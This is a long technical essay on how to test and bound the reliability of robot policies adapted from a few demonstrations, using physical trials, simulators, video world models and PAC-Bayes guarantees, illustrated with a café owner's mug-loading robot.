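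The researchers tried this on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They ran each plan 30 times. They wanted the chosen plan's bound to be wrong at most 20% of the time, which required an error rate of 1.1% for each plan's bound. Only the corrected bound met this target over 500 repetitions of the experiment.

### Re-adapting after every failed test

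Rapid adaptation makes a lucky pass much more likely because it lets the owner test many versions of a policy. Suppose she approves a policy only if it loads 29 mugs in a row, and ends the test at the first dropped mug. After each failed test, she records another demonstration and has a new policy within minutes. If none of her changes helps, and every version succeeds 90% of the time, just short of her requirement, each version has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

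Most of these tests end early, so they average fewer than ten trials each, and ten tests fit into about eight hours. If each new policy took a week to make, the same ten tests would take more than two months.

The owner should draw new mugs and positions to test each version. If she demonstrates the mug position that caused a failure and then tests the same 29 positions again, the new policy may pass without having improved anywhere else. Fresh conditions don't lower the 40% figure, which is already based on a fresh set of trials for every version.

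She needs an error budget, which limits the chance of a wrong approval across the whole series. Keeping this chance at 5% over ten tests leaves about 0.5% for each, which requires 51 successes in a row instead of 29. If she doesn't know how many versions she will make, she can allow 2.5% for the first test and halve the allowance for each later one. The total chance never exceeds 5%, even though each new policy depends on the earlier failures. The first test then requires 36 successes in a row, the second 42 and the tenth 95.

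The longer test also rejects good policies more often. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time has a 75% chance of passing the 29-trial test, but only a 38% chance of passing the 95-trial test. The owner therefore has a reason to run her offline checks before each physical test, so that she doesn't use part of the budget on a policy with an obvious fault.

The owner can use the error budget more efficiently if she makes several candidate policies before testing any. Five policies form ten pairs, so splitting a 5% budget equally leaves 0.5% for each comparison. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that passes the share of each settled comparison on to those still open and directs further trials to policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods. The owner has to decide how to share the budget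 before the first trial, so she can't add a policy she made in response to the results. The ranking also doesn't show whether the best of the five is good enough.

She should also set the other rules in advance. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of trials and the method for choosing starting conditions before any trial begins. The owner's plan should also define success, limit the number of re-adaptations, and say what happens if someone interrupts a trial. If she decides only afterwards that a mug lying sideways in the rack counts as loaded, she gives the policy another way to pass.

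Even with a sound 5% test, more than 5% of the approved policies can be inadequate. Suppose that, of 100 policies, 90 succeed exactly 90% of the time and ten succeed 99% of the time. The 29-trial test would approve about four of the inadequate policies and seven of the good ones, so more than a third of the approved policies would be inadequate. This share depends on how good the adapted policies usually are, so estimating it requires evidence from many tasks.

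### Whether the trials resemble later use

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that later use resembles them. Trials that repeat the same scene may not be independent. In the towel experiment, the 50 trials with each policy consisted of five starting arrangements repeated ten times. If the owner tests four mug positions five times each, and the position completely determines the outcome, her 20 trials contain only as much information as four. A perfect record would then give a one-sided lower bound of 47% instead of 86%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two, since outcomes also vary when a scene repeats.

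One trial can also affect the next. A motor may warm up, or a badly placed mug may block part of the rack. Sandhu and colleagues' automated method makes this more likely because each attempt starts with the scene as the last one left it. An independent random reset before each trial reduces this dependence.

In their 2025 experiments, Snyder and colleagues tried to keep the lighting constant and randomised the order of trials, so that wear on the robot would affect both sides of a comparison equally. Where they could, they also had different people give the demonstrations and judge the results. These precautions make a comparison fairer, but a result obtained under constant lighting may not hold under other lighting.

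Suppose the owner's 20 successes all came in the afternoon, and 30% of the café's mugs arrive in the evening. If she knows nothing about how the policy performs under the evening lamps, her afternoon lower bound of 83.2% supports an overall lower bound of only 58%. Drawing trials at random from the whole day would give her a valid bound on the overall rate, but only about six of 20 trials would fall in the evening. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time in the evening has a 12% chance of succeeding in all six. If evening performance matters in its own right, she needs a separate evening test.

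Changing the objects can have an even larger effect. Snyder and colleagues tested a policy that used one arm to set a fallen mug upright and the other to wipe up spilled coffee. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a short blue mug and a white towel, but in 28% of 50 with a tall cyan mug and a checkered towel. Both objects changed, so the experiment doesn't show which one caused the drop.

It is hard to guess which changes will matter. In the 2024 simulations of Vincent and colleagues, success fell sharply when a can was made lime green and the floor beige, but a policy that lifted a cube still performed well when the cube was made blue. The owner could add a safety margin to her bound. If she assumes that the failure rate in use is at most five points higher than in her tests, the lower bound falls from 86.1% to 81.1%. But she has to choose that margin herself, and five points would be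 far too small for the new mug and towel, which lowered success by 52 points.

Testing the new condition directly takes little time when the drop is that large. STEP would have detected the effect of the new mug and towel after 8 to 13 trials in each condition, depending on the maximum number of trials set beforehand. Five evening trials would take the owner 25 minutes, and a policy whose success rate had fallen to 50% under the lamps would have a 3% chance of passing all five.

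## Using simulators and world models as evidence

A simulated arm can attempt the mug rack a thousand times overnight without breaking a mug or touching anyone's hand, while each physical attempt takes the café owner four or five minutes. But the simulated results only show how the policy behaves in the simulator. Before she can use them as evidence about the café, she needs separate grounds for believing that the simulator matches it.

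### How a policy runs without a robot

A physics simulator stores the shape, position, mass and friction of every object and uses the equations of mechanics to compute how the objects move. At each step it draws the scene as the robot's cameras would see it, passes the image to the policy, applies the policy's action to the simulated motors, and computes where everything has moved. This is a closed-loop test, and the simulator can score it automatically because it tracks every object's position.

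Someone has to build a simulated scene before a policy can be tested in it. For the experiments in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, the researchers recreated a Franka arm and its two cameras in a simulator, scanned the room, covered the simulated table with the texture of the real one, and generated 3D models of about 120 objects from one photograph each. They then adjusted the lighting to maximize the policy's performance in simulation. The owner would have to model her counter and rack only once, but each new kind of cup would add work.

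A world model replaces the program with a neural network trained on video. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next actions and generates the images that should follow. A rollout starts from a real photograph of the counter. The policy computes an action from the photograph, the world model generates the next few images, and the policy computes its next action from those.

A world model can be used without measuring the mug's friction. But it produces only a video, with no stored mug position to check, so a person or another AI model has to watch the video and decide whether the task succeeded. Errors also compound, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three robot policies inside five world models and notes that the same policy can take different actions in different world models. Two world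 models can therefore test different behaviour, even when they start from the same photograph.

### Ranking policies, predicting success and finding danger

Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on the real arm, but 30%, 40% and 50% of the time in a simulator. The simulator ranks them correctly, and the Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely the paired rates follow a straight line, is 1, its maximum. Yet every predicted success rate is 40 percentage points too low. An owner could use this simulator to choose the best of the three policies, but not to check whether a policy succeeds 85% of the time.

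A simulator might predict success rates perfectly but reveal nothing about danger, because its simulated counter is always empty. Even if a simulator's success rates are badly wrong, it may still show the arm moving toward a person's hand, and the owner can then check for that behaviour on the real arm with a dummy.

Showing that a simulator does one of these things well is therefore only weak evidence that it does the others well. Most published comparisons with real robots concern how well simulators rank policies.

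### Correcting a simulator with real trials

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses a few real trials to measure the simulator's error. The tester draws a large number of scenes at random from the conditions she cares about and runs the policy on all of them in simulation. She then picks some of those scenes at random, recreates them on the real counter, and runs the policy there as well. If f is the simulated score for a scene and Y the real score for the same scene, then

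estimate = (mean of f over all simulated runs) + (mean of Y − f over the pairs).

In an invented example, the adapted mug policy averages 0.80 over 1,000 simulated runs. In the 40 scenes that the owner also tries on the arm, it averages 0.65 in reality and 0.78 in simulation. The simulator overestimates performance by 0.13 on these scenes, so the corrected estimate of real performance is 0.80 + (0.65 − 0.78) = 0.67.

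The estimate is slightly above the real average of 0.65 because the simulator scored the 40 scenes a little lower than the full thousand, which suggests that the 40 were slightly harder than usual. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate's average over repeated draws of scenes still equals the true success rate because the simulated terms cancel.

Without the correction, the owner would have been confident in a wrong estimate. The 1,000 simulated runs alone give a 95% interval of about 77.5% to 82.5%, and more simulations would only narrow that interval around the wrong number.

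The saving in real trials is modest. In experiments with a physical Franka arm, SureSim needed 20–25% fewer real trials than a method that used real trials alone. The reason is visible in the approximate variance of the estimate,

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

where n is the number of pairs and N the number of simulated runs. More simulation shrinks the second term, which is usually small already. The first term shrinks only with more real trials or a simulator that predicts individual outcomes better.

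In the invented example, suppose the real and simulated outcomes differ in seven of the 40 pairs, so the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.40. SureSim's estimate then has a margin of error of about 12.6 points either way. Forty real trials alone would give a margin of 14.8 points, and it would take about 55 to match SureSim. A simulator that gets 33 of 40 outcomes right therefore saves only about a quarter of the real trials. Unlimited simulation would reduce the margin from 12.6 points to 12.4.

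The table gives the corresponding figures from the experiments, each with 60 pairs. The first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was then tested on other objects. The other two rows are for π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned on seven objects and tested on many more.

| Policy and test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real trials saved |
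|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Based on the variances in the first row, the expected saving would be about 48%. The actual saving was smaller, probably partly because SureSim's intervals hold for any number of trials and must allow for differences from −1 to 1, while real scores range only from 0 to 1.

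In the last row, π0's average real score was 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulator's own errors added noise. The owner hopes for a policy like that, so she can expect simulation to help least when the policy is nearly good enough.

Single outcomes are hard to predict even with a careful copy of the scene, because repeated attempts from the same starting position can end differently. The researchers gave both versions of the policy the same random numbers and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly shifted starting positions, but correlations reached only about 0.6 to 0.7.

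SureSim's guarantee also depends on drawing all the scenes from the same population. In the experiments, the researchers took the extra simulated objects from a digital collection, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. π0 averaged 0.82 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects may have been slightly harder. If the owner's thousand simulated mugs differ from the mugs on her tray, the correction can't remove the resulting bias.

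The main difficulty for rapid adaptation is that the correction applies to only one policy. The 0.13 measures the simulator's error on this mug policy. If the owner adds an eleventh demonstration, the new policy may fail in other ways, which the simulator may reproduce better or worse, so she needs new pairs. At 14.8 manual attempts an hour, running 60 real trials instead of 75 saves about an hour per policy, before subtracting the time spent building the scenes.

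### Robot policies inside a video model

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings instead of building scenes by hand. Given a starting image and a sequence of arm poses, the fine-tuned model generates what the robot's four cameras would see. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot.

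The main test used eight versions of one company's VLA on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the generated eight-second videos and marked each a success or a failure. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and the predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were lower. The result supports using the video model to choose between versions of this VLA, but not to estimate how often any of them succeeds.

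The team then tested scenes absent from the training data. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to a photograph from the robot's overhead camera, and another version of Veo generated the other three camera views. The team also built matching real scenes. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background would reduce it more, and a new object to handle would reduce it the most.

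To score the model's ranking, the team found the largest gap in real performance between each condition and any other that the model ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these gaps. Swapping two conditions with similar real performance therefore adds little to the score. The score was 0.06, where 0 means a perfect ranking. The correlation was 0.86, but it was calculated from only a few conditions.

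The new-object test most resembles the café's mugs case, but it was the least informative for comparing policies because all five did badly, leaving little difference for the model to detect. The videos did show why the best policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for instance, it went for a more familiar banana.

The same editing can put hazards into a scene without exposing anyone to them. The team generated scenes that each had a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. Another AI model then kept only those where a safe response depended on understanding both the image and the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the arm in the generated video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The team then staged these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

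This is good evidence that a world model can reveal a danger before the robot meets a person. It does not show how reliably the model does this, because the study gives examples without counting false alarms or missed dangers. The owner could edit a hand into a photograph of her rack in the same way. A hundred videos in which the arm avoids the hand would still be weak evidence of safety, because the generated hand may not move like a waiter's and the video doesn't measure how hard the arm presses.

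The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. The team lists contact with small objects and the eight-second limit as remaining weaknesses.

### The design behind a correlation of 0.989

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlation among these studies. They trained a world model on DROID, a large set of recordings from one type of robot arm, and tested it against RoboArena, a benchmark of real trials on the same type of robot. They ran each of eight policies inside the world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first camera images of RoboArena episodes. The 4,186 rollouts took about 100 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The same number of physical attempts would take 283 hours at the manual rate.

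OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every rollout from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues then compared each policy's average with its score on the RoboArena leaderboard and found a correlation of r = 0.989. This correlation uses eight points, one for each policy, so it doesn't show whether the world model got individual rollouts right.

The scoring rules gave partial credit when the world model failed. A policy earned 3 points if the simulation broke down as the gripper touched the object, and 4 if it broke down later in the interaction. This is sensible for ranking policies because they would otherwise lose points for the world model's mistakes. But it means the score partly measures how far the policy got before the simulation failed, rather than whether it would have finished the task.

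Using the plain success rate instead lowered r to 0.901. With only eight policies, the 95% interval for that figure is 0.54 to 0.98 by a standard approximation. Replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge gave correlations of 0.944 for the points and 0.876 for the success rate, so the result doesn't depend on one judge, though its strength varies.

Some of these choices would be dangerous in a safety test. GPT-4o saw one image per second, so it could miss a brief touch between images. It scored each half of a rollout separately, and the higher score became the final score. A policy that loaded a mug in the first half and knocked it onto the floor in the second would keep full marks.

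Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and report a correlation of 0.970 between the resulting scores and the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. They suggest that this could allow safe evaluation before robots go to such places, but they did not compare the scores with trials in mines or spacecraft. The order of the policies barely changed when the surroundings did, which could also happen if the world model ignored the surroundings.

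### Overrated policies and vanishing objects

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) tested an early version of the method now called WorldGym on policies that were and were not represented in its world model's training data. That data included rollouts of OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. The researchers then used the world model to estimate the success rates of OpenVLA and of versions with random noise added to their actions. The test used LIBERO in place of the real world, so the "true" rates below also come from a simulator.

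| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With slight noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With more noise, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With heavy noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underrated the familiar policy, OpenVLA, on every set of tasks and overrated every unfamiliar one. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it still preserves rankings. It does so among the noisy policies and among OpenVLA's four sets of tasks, but not between OpenVLA and the noisy policies. A simple average over the four sets gives OpenVLA 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model. The slightly noisy version had 0.09 in LIBERO and 0.50 in the world model, so the world model ranked a nearly useless policy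 above a fairly good one. The margins of error are wide enough for the reversal to be chance, but the world model clearly failed to reproduce the gap of more than 50 points in LIBERO.

The café owner faces a similar comparison. Her base policy may well resemble the policies in the world model's training data, while her adapted policy makes movements that are rare in that data. Adaptation doesn't add random noise to actions, so the error could be smaller for her, but the error could still make the adapted policy look better than the base policy when it is worse.

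The world model followed the arm's movements well but had trouble with contact. In one video an orange vanished, and in another an object turned into something else. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the training videos contained far more images of the gripper moving freely than of it touching things.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven video models on eight tasks, using real recordings of both successful and failed attempts. They found that good short clips can be misleading about how well a model predicts longer ones. In the first eight seconds, Stable Video Diffusion matched the real video slightly better than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, scoring 14.05 against 13.65 on a standard measure of pixel agreement where higher is better. Between 32 and 40 seconds, it scored only 6.88, against 12.83 for Cosmos. Adding a memory that kept the first image and a summary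 of earlier ones raised another model's score in the last interval from 13.37 to 17.41.

A model can also receive the robot's actions but generate motion that barely depends on them. If the generated arm doesn't do what the policy commanded, the rollout doesn't test that policy. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with no information about the actions scored 0.158. One common way of supplying the actions raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing the commanded pose as a picture aligned with the video raised it to 0.353.

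Videos with this fault can even score higher on common measures of video quality. Background stability correlated negatively (−0.45) with human ratings of whether the rollout matched reality, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. A general vision-language model's judgements of contact and friction also correlated poorly with the human ratings (−0.11).

Ma and colleagues trained their own judge to replace human raters. It gave the same score as people for 87.8% of videos and a score within one point for 99.2%. They describe this as near-perfect agreement, which seems too generous. On their scale of 0 to 3, a 2 means that the world model predicted the right outcome with flawed images, and a 1 means that it predicted the wrong outcome with good ones. A one-point error can therefore count a wrong prediction as right, and the agreement figures don't separate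 these errors from harmless ones.

### From earlier policies to the new one

Suppose the owner has compared her simulator with the real arm for months, and its evaluations of every version of the plate policy have been accurate. She has some reason to expect it to evaluate the newly adapted mug policy accurately too, because the counter, cameras and arm are the same. Quevedo and colleagues expect one world model to serve many policies because the same physical laws govern every task. The Veo model also continued to rank policies well when the researchers added toys and cloths that were not in the policies' training data.

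But a good record with earlier policies covers only the situations those policies got into. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. The eight policies in the Veo study were all versions of the same VLA trained on the same robots. A policy adapted to a new task can get into situations that its predecessors did not.

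In Kim's ROBOGATE experiment, one checkpoint almost always succeeded in LIBERO but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in a second simulator, so a simulated score may not hold outside the conditions that produced it. Chance can't explain the failures, since 68 in a row put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 4.3%. A mismatch between the model and the second simulator might explain them, and so might the change in tasks. Even so, moving to the café changes the conditions again, and the owner can't tell from either score which simulator the café resembles more. The second simulator's results also can't be used to rank the VLAs, because they all scored zero.

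The mug task involves contacts that plate stacking never produced. A mug's rim can catch on the rack's wires, its handle can wedge against the next mug, and a wet mug can slip as the gripper turns it over. Whether a physics simulator reproduces these events depends on shapes and friction values that nobody had reason to check while the arm stacked plates. Suppose the rim catches in a quarter of real attempts that would otherwise succeed, but never catches in simulation. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation would then succeed only 67.5% of the time on the counter.

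In a world model, the mug might pass through the wire or disappear behind it. The owner can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the WorldGym results show errors in both directions.

The problem gets worse if she makes many candidate policies and keeps the one with the best simulated score. This favours policies that load mugs well, but also policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes, for instance by pushing mugs through a wire that isn't quite solid in the simulation.

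She also can't simply update the simulator. Fine-tuning the world model on her ten demonstrations would show it mugs and racks, but nobody would have measured how well the new model agrees with reality. More data can even reduce accuracy. When Ma and colleagues added recordings from other robots to one model's training data, its score for following the real arm's path fell from 0.257 to 0.148. Adjusting a physics simulator until the new policy performs well is also risky without real trials for comparison, because the adjustment may hide the policy's faults.

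The owner can at least test the simulator on the new task before the adapted policy moves the arm. Her ten demonstrations recorded the arm's movements and the camera images that followed, including real contact between mugs and the rack. She can feed the recorded movements into the simulator, starting from the first recorded image, and check whether the simulated mug ends up where the real one did. Quevedo and colleagues checked their world model this way. She should watch the results herself, because the automatic measures of image difference they tried correlated at only about 0.4 with human judgements of whether two videos matched.

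However, all ten demonstrations end with a mug in the rack, so a world model that always shows success would pass this test. She can also guide the arm through a few deliberate failures, such as setting a mug down on the rim of the rack or releasing it too early, and check that the simulated mug tips or falls too.

If the replays look right, the simulator is worth using to search for faults. When a simulated rollout fails, she should run a simple scripted movement in the same scene. If that also fails, the problem may be the scene rather than the policy. If she wants a success rate, she still has to run the adapted policy on the real counter, in scenes she has also simulated, because replaying her own movements can't show how the simulator misjudges the policy's movements.

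## Guarantees for the adaptation procedure

Physical trials and simulator corrections apply to one policy, so the café owner has to repeat them every time she re-adapts the robot. But the adaptation procedure stays the same across tasks. If its vendor could show that the procedure nearly always produces policies that work, she might need only a few trials of her own before relying on a new policy.

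In the simplest version, the vendor fixes the procedure, picks tasks at random from those its customers need, adapts a policy to each and makes one attempt with each policy. The bounds for a single policy's success rate then apply to the procedure, with each task counting as one trial. If 59 attempts on 59 tasks all succeed, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the procedure's failure rate, averaged over tasks, is below 5%.

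Repeating the same tasks helps much less than testing new ones. Suppose the vendor makes 50 attempts on each of 20 tasks, and all 1,000 succeed. The sample still contains only 20 tasks, so up to 14% of all tasks could lead to a policy that always fails.

The calculation is also invalid if the vendor used the same 59 tasks to train the procedure or choose its settings, because the procedure may perform better on those tasks than on others. The vendor can test on new tasks, each with its own demonstrations, or use a bound that accounts for the reuse.

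### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds make it possible to use the same data for both training and evaluation, but they include a penalty that grows with the amount of tuning. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard form of learning guarantee. "Bayes" is in the name because the bounds compare a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data with one chosen afterwards.

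Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, extended a 2018 conference paper that brought these bounds to robot control. Their robots don't adapt to each new situation. A policy has to work immediately in an environment it has not met before, where "environment" can mean an obstacle course, a gust of wind or an object to grasp. The bound is

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

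The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of environments in the sample S, which come independently from a population D.
- P is a probability distribution over policies. The robot draws a policy from P before each run.
- C_S(P) is the average cost in the sampled environments. Each run costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
- C_D(P) is the expected cost in a new environment from the same population.
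- P₀, the prior, is a distribution over policies that the engineer chooses before seeing the sample.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from P₀. For a finite set of policies, it is the sum of P(π) ln[P(π)/P₀(π)] over every policy π.
- δ is the accepted probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

The divergence term is there because a wider search is more likely to find a policy that performs well on the sample only by chance. If P₀ gives equal weight to 100 policies and P puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. A divergence of 10 corresponds to picking one policy out of about 22,000.

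With a divergence of 10 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 0.10 for 1,000 sampled environments, 0.42 for 50 and 0.91 for ten. A policy that never failed in 50 environments would therefore be guaranteed a success rate of only 58%. Majumdar and colleagues use the formula for training but compute their final guarantees with a tighter version, which limits the expected cost to 1.9% for 1,000 environments and 29% for 50 when the measured cost is zero.

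The bound holds for every choice of P at once, so the engineer can search for the P that minimizes the right-hand side. The search requires knowing the cost of each candidate policy in each sampled environment, which usually means running all the policies in a simulator.

### A drone in a netted room

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a 75-gram drone that had to fly at two metres per second among large cylinders for five seconds and then land safely. The candidate policies were 100 simple steering rules that turn the drone away from nearby obstacles and differ only in how strongly they react in each direction. The researchers measured how the drone responded to commands, built a simulator from the measurements, and used 1,000 simulated obstacle courses to choose a probability distribution over the rules.

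The bound guaranteed an expected success rate of at least 88.6%, with 99% confidence. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights through real obstacle courses that were not part of its training.

The flights agree with the guarantee but are too few to confirm it. With 18 successes in 20, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 68%. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated drone on courses like the simulated ones. The physical drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The test therefore excluded the errors of a real depth sensor, which are a common source of failure.

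Majumdar and colleagues used a simulated wheeled robot to test how close the bound comes to the true success rate. They chose among 50 similar steering rules and estimated the true rate from 100,000 further obstacle courses.

| Sampled courses | Guaranteed success | Estimated true success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

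These guarantees are fairly tight because the search covered few policies. With 50 equally weighted rules, the divergence can't exceed 3.9. A neural network that chose grasps for a simulated arm had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% after training on 2,000 objects, and it succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The divergence penalty also seems to have improved the policy, because the same network trained without it succeeded on about 78% of the new objects.

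A useful guarantee is much harder to obtain for a VLA. Suppose P and P₀ are both normal distributions over the weights, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. The divergence is then the sum of the squared changes in the average weights, divided by 2σ². If training moved each of the 3.1 million weights in the smallest xArm-7 correction by a tenth of σ, the divergence would be 15,500, and the added term for 1,000 environments would be 2.8. The bound would be uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 1. A larger σ reduces the divergence, but the policy then has to work with more random noise in its weights.

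The guarantee also applies to an average over random draws from P, but the owner would install one fixed set of weights. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a deterministic policy may be preferable where safety matters and leave that case to future work.

### Too few tasks and too few data per task

Meta-learning bounds apply the same idea to a procedure that learns each new task from data. The guarantee must account for two gaps, because the vendor has seen only some of the possible tasks and the procedure learns from only a little data on each. *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning* (Rezazadeh, 2022) calls these the environment-level gap and the task-level gap, where "environment" now means the whole population of tasks.

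*Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (Amit and Meir, 2018) gives a bound with one penalty for each gap. Its method transfers knowledge from old tasks to new ones through a learned prior over models. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert, 2024) extends the approach to a choice among learning algorithms. Its bound can cover both fine-tuning from good starting weights, as in MAML, and generating the weights with a second network, as in WIZARD.

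If the prior over models is fixed in advance, the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues says that the expected loss on a new task is at most the average measured loss plus

√[(K + ln(4√n/δ)) / 2n] + √[(K + nk + ln(8mn/δ) + 1) / 2mn].

Here n is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples per task. K is the divergence caused by choosing the learning algorithm, and k is the average divergence caused by adapting to one task.

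Suppose a vendor chooses one of ten equally weighted procedures, so K = 2.3, with k = 5 and δ = 0.01. The two penalties are then as follows.

| Tasks | Examples per task | Penalty for too few tasks | Penalty for too few data per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Increasing the number of tasks a hundredfold hardly changes the last column, and increasing the data per task by the same factor doesn't change the third column. This bound therefore gives a weak guarantee for a procedure that learns from ten examples, however many tasks the vendor collects.

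The last column includes a penalty because the bound is based on each adapted model's performance on the examples it learned from. A vendor can avoid this penalty by evaluating each adapted policy on new attempts, as in the 59-task test. The number of tasks then limits how strong the guarantee can be.

Fresh attempts also test the policy in closed loop. The meta-learning bounds concern the average loss on individual examples, so if each example pairs a recorded image with the demonstrator's action, they cover only offline error. The bounds also assume independent examples, but neighbouring video frames are so alike that ten demonstrations of 200 steps each are closer to ten independent examples than to 2,000.

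Amit and Meir also assume that every task goes through the same learning process. An owner who records extra demonstrations after each failed test, instead of always stopping at ten demonstrations, is using a different process. The guarantee then covers her policy only if the vendor's tests included the same kind of re-adaptation.

### What a 95% average says about one policy

Suppose the vendor has established beyond doubt that 95% of attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. This average supports a prediction about a single attempt on a randomly chosen task. It doesn't show that the mug policy will succeed about 95% of the time, or that the owner can trust it, because, like the vendor's 90%, it can be an average over policies with very different success rates.

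Markov's inequality limits how many adapted policies can fail much more often than average. If a quantity is never negative and has average μ, it can reach or exceed a positive value a in at most a fraction μ/a of cases. So if policies fail 5% of the time on average, at most 10% of them (0.05/0.5) can fail at least half the time. This limit is reached if one policy in ten fails on half of its attempts and the rest never fail. An owner who then adapts her robot to ten randomly chosen tasks has a 65% chance of getting at least one of the bad policies. The same average would also allow up to one policy in 20 to fail every time.

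If the arm hits someone in one rollout in a thousand, averaged over all adapted policies, one policy in a hundred could still hit someone in one rollout in ten.

The vendor can estimate how much the failure rate varies between policies by making two independent attempts with each. If every policy fails 5% of the time, both attempts will fail on 0.25% of tasks. If one policy in ten fails half the time and the others never fail, both will fail on 2.5%. The share of policies that fail at least half the time is at most four times the share of tasks on which both attempts fail, which gives a limit of 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases takes hundreds of tasks, since 400 tasks would produce about one double failure in the first case and ten in the second.

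The procedure's average success rate is most useful when combined with a few trials of the new policy. On their own, five successes in a row support a 95% lower bound of only 55% on the mug policy's success rate. At most 10% of adapted policies fail half the time or more, and each of those has at most a 1-in-32 chance of passing all five trials. At least 77% of all adapted policies pass, so at most about 0.4% of those that pass have a failure rate of 50% or more. This bound applies to the mug policy if the mug task is a random draw from the vendor's tasks.

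To estimate how many approved policies are inadequate, the owner needs evidence from many tasks, and the vendor's average therefore provides some of it. But five trials mainly catch very bad policies. By the same calculation, up to 11% of the policies that pass could still fail at least 20% of attempts.

### When users choose the tasks

Nearly all the café owner's tasks involve crockery, so they aren't a random sample of the vendor's list. If crockery makes up 5% of the vendor's tasks, the procedure could fail on every crockery task and still succeed on 95% of the vendor's tasks.

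A user's choice of tasks also depends on the robot's earlier results. Once it can load mugs, she may try wine glasses, then glasses with thinner stems if those go well. The tasks become harder because the robot did well, so they aren't independent draws from a fixed population. Users may also keep the easy jobs for themselves and give the robot the awkward ones.

Tasks can also differ in who demonstrates them. Zakerinia and colleagues define a task as a data distribution together with a dataset drawn from it, so if the vendor's trained operators recorded all the test demonstrations, the guarantee doesn't cover the owner's hesitant demonstrations of the same mug task.

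Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to populations that change by a limited amount. If the new population D′ satisfies KL(D′‖D) ≤ B, the bound gives the highest expected cost that any such population could produce. They tested it in simulation with obstacles whose average radius was 11 centimetres larger than in training, which corresponds to B = 0.082. With 5,000 training courses, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, compared with 93.0% for an unchanged population. The robot's actual success rate among the larger obstacles was about 92%. The guarantee fell much further than the robot's performance because it has to cover the worst change of that size.

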